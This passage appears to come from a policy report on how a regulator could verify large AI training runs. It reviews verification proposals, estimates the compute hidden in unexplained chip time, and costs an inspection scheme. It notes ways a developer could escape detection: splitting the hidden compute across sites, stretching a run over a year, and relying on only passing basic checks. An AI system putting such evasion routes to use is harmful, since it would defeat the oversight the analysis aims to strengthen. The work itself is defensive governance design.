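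A trained detector could improve on random selection here. The regulator can create its own examples by running known training jobs and known customer services, as Kimpson did with a single chip, so it doesn't have to wait for violations. The detector would identify only the type of work, so inspectors would still have to compare its result with what the developer declared. Each developer's jobs share the same software and habits, so the 20,000 jobs are less informative than 20,000 independent examples would be. For the same reason, a detector trained on 39 developers might fail on jobs from the fortieth.

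### Full verification or lighter checks?

Some researchers want to account for nearly all large-scale AI computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks. Inspectors would confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, and rule out undeclared work at both known and hidden data centers.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon. The technical ones need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until that research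 is done.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data center could keep a register of what its chips do. Inspectors would rerun some of the recorded work and then check whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run. A site with 20,000 of the chips assumed in the earlier examples, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, could perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 90 percent of the chip time, the remaining 10 percent allows about 6.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold.

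Over a year, however, the same 10 percent would allow about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and ten such sites working together could reach 6.2 × 10^25 in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers too. They also suggest limiting the connections out of each group of chips, so that the chips could run models for users but not efficiently join a larger training run. Most of the methods they review need years of development, though physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

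Both papers are mainly about agreements between countries, where the cheater may be a government with its own intelligence service. But a domestic regulator can use its legal powers to deter some violations without watching every chip. Full verification also has serious drawbacks. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Even ordinary tax supervision can feel excessive. In 2024, only 49 percent of large UK businesses told HMRC that the administrative burden was reasonable.

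The choice depends mostly on how much harm one missed run could do. If the aim is to ensure companies file accurate notices, lighter checks are probably enough. If one secret run could cause a catastrophe, a 25 percent chance of missing it is far too high, and the case for watching every large cluster is much stronger. Governments could not reliably watch every large cluster today, so they would have to begin with lighter checks in either case.

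### An illustrative scheme

A regulator could do a basic check of every developer, choose some at random for deep checks, and check further when evidence calls for it. The table assumes, as in the discussion of wrong flags, that a document check costs €100,000 and a site visit costs €2 million.

| Type of check | Developers per year | What it involves | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | All 40 | Two compute estimates, a list of large runs, and confirmation of the hardware from a cloud or chip supplier | €4 million |
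| Random deep check | 8, drawn by lot | Logs, interviews and a site visit | €16 million |
| Triggered deep check | Up to 4 | The same steps, after a letter has failed to settle the doubt | €8 million |

A tip, an unexplained cluster or a failed basic check could trigger a deep check. Suppose basic checks lead to a deep check of 40 percent of violators, and deep checks find 80 percent of hidden runs. One developer in five also faces a random deep check each year, so a violator would have a 52 percent chance of a deep check, and the regulator would catch it about 42 percent of the time.

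A careful violator that passed every basic check could be caught only by a random check, and the chance of that would be 16 percent. That is slightly more than the 14 percent needed to deter the €10 billion developer in the earlier example. With six random checks instead of eight, the chance would fall to 12 percent, and that developer could expect to profit from hiding the run.

The random checks would also slowly give the regulator its first evidence about the base rate of violations. After five years, the regulator would have completed 40 checks. If it had found no violations, it could be 95 percent confident that the average rate over those years was below about 9 percent.

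The scheme would cost €28 million a year. To break even, it would have to find or prevent about three hidden runs a year if each were worth €10 million to catch, or one every three or four years if each were worth €100 million. The basic checks cost only €4 million of that total, and the AI Office could begin much of that work now by requesting records from developers.
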